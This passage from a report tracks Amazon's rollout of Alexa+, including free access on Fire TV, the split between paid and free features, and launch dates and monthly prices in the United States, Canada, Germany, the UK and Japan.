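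A larger exception followed on 19 August, when Amazon made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States. Android Authority's *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* (2026) reports that this had previously required Prime or a subscription. Amazon's undated help page, *General Questions about Alexa+*, gives the older rule that neither Echo nor Fire TV had a free version. Households that had lost free voice use in February could get it back 28 weeks later, but only through their televisions.

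Amazon says that viewers using the free version on Fire TV can ask for a thriller and then for "something newer", see who is at the front door through a Ring camera, dim the lights or lock a door. Amazon reserves Alexa Routines, searches for particular moments in Ring recordings and more advanced home automation settings for people who pay or have Prime. Alexa+ on an Echo also remained a paid benefit. The division makes commercial sense because Amazon can earn money when someone finds something to watch or buy, but not when someone sets a kitchen timer.

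Amazon again upgraded eligible devices automatically. It said that customers held nearly twice as many conversations on Fire TV as with the original Alexa, and chose the assistant's top recommendation more than 40% more often. PPC Land noted that Amazon gave no period, baseline or method for either number. The second number is a relative increase, so if people used to pick the first suggestion in 20 searches out of 100, a 40% increase would bring that to 28.

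### The same pattern in other countries

Amazon followed the same sequence in Canada, but faster. Early access there lasted 29 weeks, compared with 44 in the United States, and ended on 11 June 2026. Canadians had the same three choices: unlimited use through Prime, unlimited use through a subscription, or a limited text chat for everyone else. Free use on Fire TV reached Canada on 3 December. The free offer still didn't include Alexa+ on an Echo (Quintet, 2026, *Alexa+ Is Now Free on Fire TV in Canada, No Prime Needed*).

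| Country | Start of early access | General availability | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 March 2025 | 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 |
| Germany | 7 May 2026 | Not by 10 November 2026 | €22.99 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Still to come at launch | ¥3,000 |

Mexico had early access by the time of the US release, and Rausch told Tuohy that closed tests were under way in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Germans could join from 7 May by asking for an invitation or buying a compatible new Echo, according to *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* (2026). In June, *Alexa+ ohne Warteliste* (Nicolas, 2026) listed discounted devices from €27 that came with preferential access, letting buyers past the waitlist. That was far below the $99.99 that Amazon had asked for the Echo Dot Max in the United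 States.

The German launch report gave 15 September as the end of free use. Alexa+ was still in early access eight weeks after that date, when Hüber reported in *Alexa+ im Browser* that Alexa.com had opened to German participants. The website had reached the United Kingdom on 20 July, according to Wilmot's *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (2026). Both countries got the web version after the assistant itself, as the United States had.

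Early access expanded to Japan on 29 October. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reports that early access is free and that Amazon plans to charge ¥3,000 a month afterwards, except to Prime members, who will get the service as part of their membership.
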